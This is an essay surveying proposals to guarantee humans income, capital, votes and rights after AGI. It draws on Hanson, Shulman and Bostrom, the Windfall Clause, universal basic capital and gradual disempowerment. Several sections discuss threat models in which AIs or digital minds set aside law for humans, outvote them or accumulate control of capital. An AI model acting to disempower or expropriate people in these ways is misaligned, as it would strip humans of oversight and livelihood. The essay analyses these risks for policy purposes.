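In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court refused an Amish employer the same exemption for his workers, reasoning that the tax system could not work if every religious group could opt out. Congress granted the exemption in 1988 to Amish workers with Amish employers. A legislature can be more generous than a court because its exemption need not become a principle that others can use.

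The Amish exemption is easier to sustain because few people have it, but that might change. There are now about 400,000 Amish, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years. If that continued for two centuries, which is unlikely, there would be about 400 million, more than the present population of the United States. Other taxpayers would probably want to renegotiate the exemption long before then.

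North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, is a more extreme case. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there by hunting, fishing and gathering, and they usually attack visitors. Their bows could not stop the Indian navy, but India bans outsiders from the island and patrols the surrounding waters. When the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who landed illegally in 2018, the police arrested the people who had helped him get there and left the islanders alone.

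The islanders have never signed a treaty and have no votes or lawyers. They would notice a landing, but they would not know if the rule that prevents landings had been repealed. Their protection depends on the restraint of people they have never met, who know what contact did elsewhere. The Great Andamanese, on neighbouring islands, numbered several thousand when the British settled there in 1858. Disease and violence had reduced them to 19 by 1961.

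India gives up almost nothing by leaving North Sentinel alone, because the island is small and nobody has found anything valuable on it. India has been less careful where protecting a people's isolation would interfere with roads or development. In 2002 its Supreme Court ordered the closure of a main road through the reserve of the Jarawa, another Andaman people, but local officials kept the road open. In 2022 the government approved a port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, partly on land reserved for tribal peoples, including the isolated Shompen. The government says the project will not displace them.

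### Cheap and costly guarantees

Most of the guarantees that survived were little burden to whoever could have ended them. The Amish gave up their pensions in return for their exemption, and North Sentinel has no port, so outsiders lose little by leaving it alone. The Māori seats may benefit one of the parties that has wanted to abolish them. This is mildly encouraging for guarantees after AGI, since a much richer economy could easily spare a few islands or pay for many exemptions. Several later proposals for places without AI depend on this.

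But the perceived cost of a guarantee depends partly on what officials believe. Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck because officials thought leaving her alone would be expensive, though it would have cost the state very little. Costs also change. The forest on Great Nicobar was cheap to protect until India wanted a port there. A guarantee that survives only because it is cheap is least reliable when someone finds a better use for what it protects. Expensive guarantees can also last, as state pensions have, but pensioners can vote to defend them.

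These cases can't show how likely a new guarantee is to last. They are a few well-known examples, mostly from countries with working courts, and groups that lost their protection early and then vanished are less likely to be well known. Once a guarantee has survived, it is also easy to conclude that keeping it took little sacrifice. The constitutional data come from a nearly complete list, but they measure how long documents last, not how long promises are kept. Guarantees that take little sacrifice also tend to be the ones that protect small groups and attract sympathy, so the cases give little idea of how long sympathy would last if restraint took much more. Humans after AGI may also lack an advantage that the people of North Sentinel have, which is that the strangers they depend on are human and can imagine being in their place.

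## Children and votes when minds can be copied, 1994 to 2021

A parliament or a court can take away a reserved seat or the chance to have children, as happened to the Anglo-Indians and Carrie Buck. Votes and shares can also lose their value without being taken away, if the number of holders grows fast enough. Human populations grow too slowly for this to matter much within a lifetime, but populations of digital minds might grow much faster. The earliest proposals for a lasting human share came from writers who tried to work out what would happen if they did.

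### The copied lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it before anyone can design an equally intelligent machine from scratch. This model, which he called an upload, would behave like the original person and could do the same job, and anyone with the hardware could copy it. A copy needs no upbringing or training, so if someone paid, the upload population could grow as fast as factories could build computers to run it.

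Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more of her. She agrees to a copy if its wages would make its life worth living, even after it repays the loan that bought its computer. She keeps agreeing as long as contract lawyers earn enough for this. Even if only a few uploads reason this way, contract lawyers' wages soon fall to nearly the lowest that any such upload will accept, and a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of her.

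Hanson expected other people's wages to fall too, but total wealth to rise, so he thought ordinary humans could end up better off if they owned part of the new economy, for example through shares in companies that lend to uploads. If voters demanded protection, he preferred taxing uploads and their copies to banning them, though he noted that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy was counted separately. He thought people who didn't want many copies of themselves should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". He said little about voting, except that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification.

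### Laws that AIs would want to keep

The humans in Hanson's scenario would own a lot but have little power, so their safety depends on the uploads' reasons for letting them keep their property. He compared the uploads to short people, who could in principle kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because blond people might be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall.

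In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson extended the argument to AIs in general. He compared humans living among far more capable AIs to someone choosing a country to retire to, who would care more about whether the inhabitants respected property than about their values. If the AIs used the same law with humans as among themselves, Hanson thought, humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income".

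Hanson gave more detail the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He argued that robbing a group takes coordination, so the group must own enough to make the effort worthwhile. The first robbery also makes the next one easier, which frightens everyone who might be next. And if the victims are well integrated into society, they will hear of the plan early, retaliate and suggest other targets. Hanson saw no more reason for AIs to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate retirees, as long as AIs gained power gradually and lawfully.

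AXRP's podcast *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) presents a later version of this argument, which is attractive because it doesn't require AIs to care about humans. However, AIs would have to see the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves. American settlers did not conclude that their own farms were at risk when Congress overrode the Kiowa treaty, because the law put tribes in a separate category. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about animals, which have legal protection only where human values call for it.

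Hanson's remedy, restated in *Chalmers Reply #2*, is to make the line between humans and AIs less salient and have both use the same institutions. That would probably help, but the AIs could redraw the line later. Copies of one mind might also coordinate much more easily than short people do. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concludes that creatures with less empathy would probably find it a bit easier to agree to ignore the law for a minority.

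### A share for people who own nothing

Even if the law held, it would only protect what people already had. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle". According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to the book, developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, only for the benefit of all people and in line with widely held moral ideals. Agreement should be easier early on, while nobody knows who will win, although few people think the matter important at that stage. The principle doesn't specify an amount or who would enforce it.

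Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn added an argument from risk in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to the risk of creating superintelligence, so in fairness she should get part of the benefit. They also argued that economic growth would make generosity cheaper. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings, 5% of output would pay everyone 40,000 dollars a year. At that level of wealth, whether the rich give anything at all matters much more than whether they give 0.1% or 10%.

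According to the encyclopedia entry *Windfall Clause*, Bostrom also first suggested that AI companies should promise to give away part of any extreme profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned this into a possible contract. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. In their example, a company that earned 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when world output was 268 trillion, would owe 488 billion.

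That comes to about 49 dollars a year for each of ten billion people. If one company's profits reached half of world output, the same formula would give each person about 5,800 dollars. But if a thousand companies shared those profits equally, none of them would owe anything. The clause covers the case where one company makes enormous profits, but it would do little about automation in general.

Companies might sign because the promise costs little in advance. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper with the same title, calculated that if a company had a 1% chance of such profits by 2060, the promise would cost it about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. This is the commitment problem again, since the company makes the promise while it is cheap and has to pay once the company is extremely powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues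 concede that the clause probably couldn't by itself stop a company that deliberately broke its promise.

The money could go to a trust with all living people as equal beneficiaries. They would receive an income rather than own the companies, although O'Keefe and colleagues also mention a variant in which the company issues shares to a nonprofit. Either way, equal benefits for "all living people" are affordable only if the number of people doesn't suddenly grow very rapidly.

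### What copying does to equal shares

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) took up that problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a draft that became a book chapter in 2021. They assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious and that its interests could then matter as much as a human's. Such a mind would seem to have a claim to a vote and a basic income.

Suppose a country that covers the whole world gives the vote to one million digital minds, and their number doubles every year. After 13 years there are 8.2 billion of them, more than the roughly eight billion humans alive today. Ten years after that, humans cast about one vote in a thousand. Every human still has a vote, but the digital majority can lawfully change the tax and property systems, so Hanson's legal protection could fail without any robbery. He had conceded in 2009 that natives of a democracy might worry about newcomers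 voting to overturn the law under which the natives prosper.

Copies may also vote like the original. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this gives digital minds, or anyone who can pay for them, a reason to make copies to win elections.

A basic income per head fails in the same way. A state with 96 trillion dollars a year could pay eight billion humans 12,000 dollars each. Once there are as many digital minds as humans, each person gets about 6,000. Ten years later each gets about 11 dollars, which is too little to feed a human, though it might still support a digital mind. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would not save the humans either. Shulman and Bostrom note that the state would then buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human.

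Owning capital slows the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If a family has a fixed endowment of $10 million and doubles in size every generation, each member's share after ten generations is 1/1024 of the original, or just under $10,000. With 25-year generations, the family can avoid this by reinvesting enough to grow the endowment by about 2.8% a year. A family earning 5% could do that by spending less than half its return. A family of digital minds that doubled every year would need its endowment to double every year too.

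### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Even if their number were fixed, digital minds might have a stronger claim to resources than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways this could happen, and the simplest is that a digital mind might need fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving it to the human would be hard to justify in a shortage. A digital mind could also run thousands of times faster than a brain and live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

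Other routes depend on what makes a life go well. If pleasure matters, human brains may be poorly designed for it. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or sexual encounter affects them as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could build minds without that imbalance. If satisfied preferences matter, they could build a mind that mainly wants there to be at least fourteen stars, which is already true. Many people will doubt that such a mind has a good life, but Shulman and Bostrom's case doesn't depend on any single route.

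One critic, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the original paper conflates super-beneficiaries, who each gain unusually much as individuals, with a trillion ordinary minds, who outweigh humans only as a group. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks that small benefits to many people shouldn't add up to override a large loss to one. But the state's budget would have to cover all of these minds either way.

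A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Most moral views reject this. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise by comparing three ways of dividing all resources:

- A: 100% to humans.
- B: 100% to super-beneficiaries.
- C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

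C is about 99.99% as good as B by the utilitarian's standard. They suggest it may also be more than 90% as good as A by ordinary human standards, because digital minds would make the world astronomically richer and each further increase in wealth benefits people less. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, 0.01% of it would equal everything the world produces today. If it grew ten-million-fold, humans would have a thousand times today's output.

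The 90% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. It seems plausible for food, medicine and comfort, but less so for living on a particular coast or having a say in how the world is run. If the economy grew only a hundredfold, a 0.01% share would leave humans with a hundredth of today's output.

Humans and digital minds would both do well to agree in advance to C, which leaves humans 0.01% of resources, but the digital minds could take that share later. Shulman and Bostrom consider preventing this the harder problem. One approach they mention is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and who design their successors to want the same. That would require engineers to instil values that reliably last through many generations of redesign, which nobody can do yet.

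### Four remedies

Bostrom and colleagues see three options for votes: a democracy can deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new persons, or let power go to whoever pays for the most copies, an option few people would choose.

The simplest remedy is to let only humans vote. Parents could have as many children as they liked, and every child would get a full vote. But if a dying woman had her mind moved to a computer, either she would lose her vote, or she would keep it and lawmakers would need another rule for her copies. The state would also have to reserve the basic income for humans. This remedy would create a large excluded class, which Hanson thought more likely to rebel than an integrated one.

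Another approach is to fix the total number of votes. Today's voters and their existing children would hold the original votes, and anyone who created a new person would split their vote with that person. Nobody could gain power by making copies, and the rule would treat humans and digital minds alike. People could still have children, but those children would not be equal citizens. If votes also passed to children at death, an only child would inherit two votes from its parents, while four siblings would have half a vote each. Alaska's Native corporations began with a similar rule for shares, under which people born after 1971 had to wait to inherit them.

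A limit on copying could apply only to digital minds, leaving human families unrestricted. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether humans would accept such a limit for themselves. They argue that if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict how fast anyone did it, so restricting minds that can reproduce that fast need not be discrimination.

It is hard to write one limit for everybody, though. Hanson mentions that the Hutterites, an American religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century. A law that let every mind create up to nine others would affect very few humans, but a million digital minds could still outnumber humanity after five rounds of copying, perhaps within weeks. A waiting period would work better. If a new mind had to be 18 before it could copy itself, as human parents usually are, those five rounds would take over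 70 years. The law would have to count calendar years, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience 18 years in a week. All countries would also need to enforce it, or copying would move to those that didn't.

The last remedy is to make parents pay in advance. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to create a mind might first have to set aside enough money to support it fully. This would protect the basic income but not the vote, since a rich mind could pay for many new voters. It would also be the harshest remedy for poor humans. At a 5% return, guaranteeing a child 60,000 dollars a year takes 1.2 million dollars, which a woman who lives on a state payment and owns nothing could not afford. A digital mind that needs 1/120 as much, as in the energy example, would require only 10,000 dollars. Bostrom and colleagues would allow some "free" offspring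 while the economy grows. If each couple could have two children without paying, most people would hardly notice the rule, but the right to a third child would depend on wealth.

All four remedies respond to a conflict that would exist even without digital minds. A society cannot combine unlimited children, an equal share of wealth for every newborn and shares that never shrink unless total wealth grows as fast as the population. The conflict is worse for votes, because total voting power cannot grow. Among humans it might take centuries to become serious, and it may not arise at all if most people keep choosing small families. Hanson doubted that they would in the very long run, because groups that want large families would gradually make up more of the population.

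### Whether human-only rules would be unjust

The main moral objection to reserving votes or income for humans is that digital minds may matter just as much. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This principle makes it hard to justify denying a vote to an exact copy of a voter. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

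One reply is that people are entitled to favour their own community, as states do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. But an AI that works as someone's assistant may belong to that person's community more than a stranger on another continent does. Another reply is that most digital minds would be very unlike humans and might have different needs. That could justify different treatment for some of them, but not for uploads.

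Shulman and Bostrom's own defence of human privileges is more modest. Societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, and their examples are the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Protecting humans could also be a reasonable compromise among people who are unsure which moral theory is right. This defence supports reserving a small share of resources for humans much better than it supports giving them a monopoly on voting. Reserving 0.01% of resources would take almost nothing from the digital minds, but without votes they would have no say in laws about when their owners may copy, overwork or delete them.

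Designers could try to avoid the conflict by creating minds that approve of human privileges. This resembles genetically engineering children to be obedient, which most people would object to. Shulman and Bostrom answer that children have natural default preferences but digital minds may not, so designers have to choose some for them. Even so, if a mind was built to approve of an arrangement, its approval is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair. The objection would be much weaker if digital minds were not conscious, but nobody yet knows how to determine whether they are.

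### How secure a right to have children would be

If a constitution promised every human the right to have children, a legislature or a court could still break that promise, as several did in the twentieth century. After AGI, the pressure to break it might come from digital voters, but it could also come from other humans who hold shares in the same fixed endowment. But a very rich economy could easily support a few billion more humans, so there might be less reason to restrict births than there was in China in 1980.

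Parents would notice a ban on births at once, but might not notice someone breaking a limit on copying, because digital minds can run unseen in a data centre. Hanson expected some people to copy uploads secretly if governments banned copying. Parents could defy a birth limit by having the child anyway, but the state could punish them by refusing the child a vote or an income. They could go to court as long as governments still obeyed courts, though they would no longer have the leverage that workers once had.

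The right offers the least protection against dilution. A government could fully respect it while giving each new child a vote too weak to affect any outcome and a share too small to live on.

Mistakes would also be hard to undo. When a birth limit is lifted, it is already too late for some people to have children, and a population explosion of copies would be even harder to reverse. If the copies matter morally, deleting them would be killing, and taking away their votes would be a serious wrong. It is safer to start with a strict limit on copying, because it can be loosened later. Such a limit would also be easier to pass before there are digital voters with a say in it.

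## From guaranteed income to owned capital, December 2024 to June 2026

Limits on copying would stop people's shares from shrinking, but they would not help people who have no share. In December 2024 the blogger behind No Set Gauge argued that such people might live very comfortably after AGI but never influence anything important again. The debate that followed was about who should own the machines and whether owning them would be enough.

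### Rich but powerless

The blogger starts from the fact that talent is hard to buy today. Talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than about pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, had far more money than SpaceX for most of its history and still fell far behind. If AI can do the work of the best engineers, anyone with enough money can run as many copies of it as they like. Money then buys more than ever, while people without it lose the main thing they had to offer.

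A UBI could prevent poverty in this world but would not give people their influence back. The blogger's best case was a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can change much outside their own social circle.

The essayist Scott Alexander replied in 2025, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, with eight reasons to doubt that inequality would become permanent in this way. He thought it fairly likely that voters would tax great fortunes heavily once growth no longer depended on capitalists. If taxes push the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate, every fortune shrinks relative to the economy each year.

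Alexander also pointed out that people on a basic income could become investors. Someone who received $50,000, saved half of it and earned a thousandfold return would have $25 million after one year. He supposed that returns might be that high for a few years, but the result depends almost entirely on them. At an annual return of 5%, someone who saved $25,000 every year would need about 80 years to reach the same sum.

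Heavy taxes on the rich require a government that still answers to voters. Alexander therefore wondered whether officials should check which side developers tell their AI models to take in a disagreement with the government. He thought companies would readily agree to have their models side with the government if it asked now. That would protect voters from the companies, but not from a government that stopped holding elections.

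He had less faith in the companies' own promises. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its nonprofit arm. At the end of 2024 it announced plans for a new structure, and one investor said there was a lot of talk about removing the cap. The commitment problem was already emerging, before profits on that scale existed.

### Who would own the machines

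A year later, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an economist and a podcaster (Trammell and Patel, 2025) set out the economics in more detail. They argue that capital accumulation has tended to correct itself in the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich buy more equipment, each piece earns less and the workers who use it earn more. If robots can use the equipment, it keeps earning, however much of it there is, and wages no longer catch up.

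The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

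Trammell and Patel expect the real figure to be higher still, because the assets poorer people own should gain less value. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house is almost useless to an automated economy. Ownership of company shares, which should gain the most value, has a Gini coefficient well over 0.9.

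Their main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, but they also want governments to spread ownership, for example by taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. Taxing the income from capital could keep people just as comfortable, but they think only redistributing the capital itself would keep power widely spread. Otherwise, in their view, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

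A tax on capital needs international agreement, and faster growth makes that agreement more urgent. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries, and one raises its tax, so he puts all new investment in the other. He will have twice as much in the low-tax country after around a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return.

In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the heirs of today's rich would probably not own most capital either, because AIs would. He cited *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares humans after AGI to landed aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. In many countries nobody took their property, yet within two centuries they were minor players. Most of the growth went to factories and railways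 that other people had founded, often by starting small and reinvesting their profits. Diversifying would not have preserved the aristocrats' position, because they couldn't have bought shares in companies that didn't exist yet or didn't need investors.

If the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment, they keep about 37% of that share after a hundred rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter. But if the economy grows a thousandfold over those hundred rounds, the owners still end up with about 370 times their original wealth. So the comparison with the aristocracy is a stronger argument that humans would lose control than that they would stop living comfortably. It also applies only if AIs can keep what they earn, and the essay's remedy is to prevent AIs that can trade and support themselves independently.

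A more basic objection is that human property rights might not survive at all. Trammell and Patel assume that AIs able to run the whole economy will keep respecting titles issued by human courts, even titles to entire galaxies. If AIs are allowed to own property, they would probably be the best investors and accumulate most of it, and they could then exclude humans from the law, as critics of Hanson's argument feared. If AIs are not allowed to own property, humans still have to keep them from taking control of the assets they manage. Trammell and Patel explore only what follows if capital drives growth and the rules hold. Their conclusions about inequality seem right on those assumptions, but making the assumptions hold may be the harder problem.

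### From philanthropy to shutdown switches

In June 2026, Trammell and Ho ranked the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. The proposals differ most clearly in what the woman with 5,000 dollars a month could do if the payer stopped paying.

The ranking starts with philanthropy. The owners of robots value each other's cooperation, which happens to depend on each of them giving money to everyone else. If they stop giving, the woman can only appeal to their conscience or look for another donor. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

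Gifts of shares are somewhat safer than yearly donations, which a donor can simply stop. According to Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Anthropic announced a public benefit fund in October 2026 that would receive 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. At the valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that he cites, those shares would be worth about $220 to $290 per American.

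With a UBI, the woman can vote for a party that promises to resume the payments, or sue if the law still entitles her to them. Alaskans have tried both and still receive less than a third of what their dividend formula would pay. If the companies stop paying the government, for example by moving abroad, she can do nothing and her government may not be able to do much either.

A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state, mainly helps the government. As a shareholder, the state can vote on how a company is run and collect dividends wherever the company moves. But if the state keeps the money, the woman must again rely on voting and suing.

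The most ambitious political proposal for this option so far comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the American public to own 50% of the major AI companies (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts the portfolio's value at $7 trillion and objects that technology companies are a poor fit for a model that Norway and Alaska built on other industries.

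Seven trillion dollars is about $20,000 per American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, the woman would get roughly $800 a year, and the fund would have to grow more than seventyfold to pay her $60,000. That might happen if AI companies took over most of the economy, which is also when she would need the money. But a fund that owned only a few of today's companies might not own the ones that end up succeeding.

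Under universal basic capital (UBC), the woman owns income-producing assets, such as company shares, herself. Her dividends continue even if the government stops paying benefits. If a company stops paying dividends, she can vote with other shareholders to remove its directors, provided her shares carry votes. Trammell and Ho mention that new kinds of shares could also let a minority veto certain changes in company policy.

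Growiec and colleagues find that UBC is the only policy in their survey that changes who owns capital as well as who gets the income. The income also grows with the capital stock, so there is no indexing formula for anyone to quietly weaken. They warn that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate the holdings, and the cases of Russia's vouchers and Alaska's Native shares support that warning. In one scheme they describe, large companies would give part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution could depend on its domestic sales, so that moving abroad would not reduce it.

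A single grant of shares would probably not last, for the same reason the aristocrats' land did not. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, according to Trammell and Patel, and small investors cannot buy into most of them. A lasting scheme would have to keep acquiring shares in new companies, including private ones. Lawmakers would therefore have to keep enforcing it, which would bring back some of the dependence that ownership was supposed to end.

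Trammell and Ho's strongest option is UBC with shutdown switches. Each citizen would own valuable equipment or buildings, with a device that lets her redirect, turn off or even destroy them. If the payments stopped, she could turn off her machines, much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike.

The two-period example shows why this could work. The owners would break their promise to pay the workers 400, because the workers could make them lose only 10. If citizens could switch off machines that produce 500 of the economy's 1,000, paying 400 would be cheaper for the owners than losing 500. The citizens would not need to act together, because each person's machines would produce more than the owners had promised to pay that person.

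But the threat works only while the machines are hard to replace. If the economy doubles its stock of machines every year and the new ones have no switches, the citizens' share falls from half to under 2% in five years. Criminals could also force people to use their switches, and hackers might trigger them all at once. Trammell and Ho concede that a badly designed system would carry immense risks, and they present the idea mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

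Trammell and Patel had already suggested that people whom the economy doesn't need could keep some power if they could still do damage. Kulveit answered that if this worked, states would come to see free people as a danger and try to limit the damage they could do. He also noted that biological weapons, one of their examples, threaten humans much more than they threaten a state run on machines. Switches avoid part of this objection because they affect machines, not people, but a state that depended on those machines would still want to get hold of the switches.

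### Why not give people cash and let them buy shares

The woman could get some of this control by herself if she spent part of a UBI on bonds, voting shares or a family farm. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide capital anyway:

- People may save too little or invest badly, because they are used to a world in which they can work and can trust the state to look after them.
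- Concentrated ownership could harm everyone. If machines can copy themselves, the richest might use theirs to gain political power, so a person who owns capital helps to protect her neighbours too.
- The state may be able to do it more cheaply. Some investments are open only to large investors, and millions of small shareholders would struggle to get switches installed.

The risk of bad saving is a fairly weak reason, because a rule could deal with much of it. Governments already stop people from borrowing against future pensions, and Trammell and Ho note that they could do the same with a UBI. The risk from concentrated power is harder to reduce with cash. Someone who buys a holiday instead of shares gets the whole holiday but bears only a tiny part of the harm if most people do the same and a few owners end up in charge.

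Trammell and Ho are not convinced that any of this is necessary. They think the fear that states will abandon people who cannot work may be too fatalistic, and they see value in letting people choose what to buy. Trammell and Patel expect spreading capital to slow growth, because growth in an automated economy depends on how much people reinvest, and the rich tend to save more.

### A guaranteed share of AI

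Another endowment would be access to AI, computing power and robots. Money might not buy these if a few companies or governments controlled the best systems and decided, perhaps for good safety reasons, who could use them. The woman could then pay an AI to plan her holiday but not to design a factory that would compete with the AI's owner. With a guaranteed allowance, she and her neighbours could pool their computing power and robot time to build a clinic without asking a company or the state for help.

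TechSpot quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wondering whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a basic income. Everybody would get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposes treating access to AI as basic to economic life, like literacy or electricity, and creating a public wealth fund that would pay citizens directly, according to The Decoder. In the paper, OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

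Critics have reason to question how firm such support would be. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* recounts that OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have set up a public computing cluster, and that the governor vetoed it. The bill also contained safety rules for AI developers, so the lobbying doesn't show that OpenAI objected to the cluster.

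An allowance on a company's servers is closer to a UBI than to property, because the company can change the terms or close the account. A computer in the woman's house is harder to take away, but it loses value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that chips used for AI lose 30% of their value each year, which would leave hers with 17% of their original value after five years. A lasting guarantee would therefore have to be a share of whatever computing power exists at the time.

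Resale is less dangerous with a computing allowance that renews every month than it was with Russian vouchers, because someone who sells January's computing power still gets February's, as long as she cannot sign away future months. A ban on resale would be hard to enforce without watching what people do with their AI. Wide access to computing power would also help people who want to build weapons, so this guarantee conflicts with safety rules more directly than a guarantee of shares does.

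### Taxing a guarantee away

Suppose a constitution gives every person some property and forbids anyone to take it. A legislature may still be able to tax the property, legally shrinking the holding while the holder keeps her title. If the tax takes 2% of the holding each year and the holding earns nothing, 98% is left after one year, about 82% after ten and about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) after a century.

The holding keeps its value only if it earns about 2.04% a year (1.0204 × 0.98 = 1) and its owner reinvests all of it. If she also spends 3% of the holding each year, it must earn about 5.2%. To keep its share of an economy that grows by 10% a year, it must earn about 12.2% even if she spends nothing. Company shares might earn that much, but a home or a forest that she leaves alone would earn no income to pay the tax.

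Rising land prices can make the tax worse. Suppose the woman's home is on land worth $100,000, and demand from data centres raises its value to $10 million. A 2% tax would rise from $2,000 to $200,000 a year, more than three times her income. She could sell and become rich, but she would then have money instead of a guaranteed place to live.

A legislature could do this with good intentions. Trammell and Patel explain that land is attractive to tax because its owners cannot move it abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Growiec and colleagues add that energy is fairly easy to tax because existing equipment measures electricity use. Either tax could help pay for a guaranteed income. But land is also one of the first things a settlement would reserve for humans, and every human needs energy.

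The danger would be greater if digital minds or the owners of data centres controlled the legislature. They could tax each piece of land, unit of energy or kilogram of matter according to its most profitable use, so a garden would owe as much as a server hall. Trammell and Patel point out that nobody will want to own land that is taxed at more than it can earn. But that limit depends on what a server hall could earn from the land, so the tax could still be more than a gardener can pay.

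The simplest protection is an exemption for a particular thing, such as one home or one basic share per person. This is better than exempting a fixed amount, such as the first $500,000 of property, which would protect less and less as prices rose. Alaska's Native corporations, for example, pay no property tax on their land while it remains undeveloped. A progressive tax could also spare small holdings while reducing large fortunes, as Alexander hopes, whereas a flat tax would shrink both.

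The state could instead divide the revenue equally. If everyone pays 2% of what they own and gets back an equal share of the total, anyone who owns less than the average gains. But they would again depend on a yearly payment, which a legislature could reduce by counting digital minds as recipients. Either protection would have to be as hard to repeal as the guarantee itself.

### How secure the endowments would be

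The five questions have different answers for different kinds of property.

| | Shares | Land or a home | AI access and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break it? | Lawmakers, or managers who withhold profits | Lawmakers, through compulsory purchase | The company that runs the system, or a regulator |
| Would holders notice? | A missed dividend, yes; profits shifted to another company, probably not | An eviction, yes; a slowly rising tax, often late | A closed account, yes; a slightly worse model, perhaps not |
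| Who could respond? | Shareholders, if enough of them vote together or sue | The owner, in court and at her own expense | Holders of switches, at once; users of a rented service, only by complaining or changing provider |
| Can it lose value without being broken? | Yes, if growth moves to companies outside the scheme | Yes, through taxes or damage to the surroundings | Yes, as hardware ages and other people's systems improve |
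| Can it be restored? | Mostly, by issuing new shares | Often not, after someone has built on it | Access, easily; lost ground against competitors, perhaps not |

Shares are harder for a government to take away than a guaranteed income. It can end a UBI by leaving it out of a budget, but to take shares from every citizen it has to act openly against millions of owners. Shares offer less protection against slow losses, because the law has to keep adding new companies and keep the tax low. Owners still need an effective vote to influence those decisions.

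## Political voice when states no longer need human labour, 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, two groups of writers gave reasons to expect legislators to stop listening to people whose work nobody needs, even if every citizen kept the right to vote.

### Why states have served their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a modern state serves its citizens partly because it needs them. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so the state gains when they are healthy and educated and loses when they strike or refuse to fight. If AI companies paid most taxes and AI systems replaced clerks and soldiers, citizens would have little influence over the state except through elections.

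No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes it to competition, as machines become a better choice than people in almost every role. Politicians might first ask AI systems which laws to pass, then have them write the laws, and eventually ask them what the law is. Each step could improve the government's work, but a voter who wanted to change a policy would have to persuade a minister who no longer knew how it worked. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

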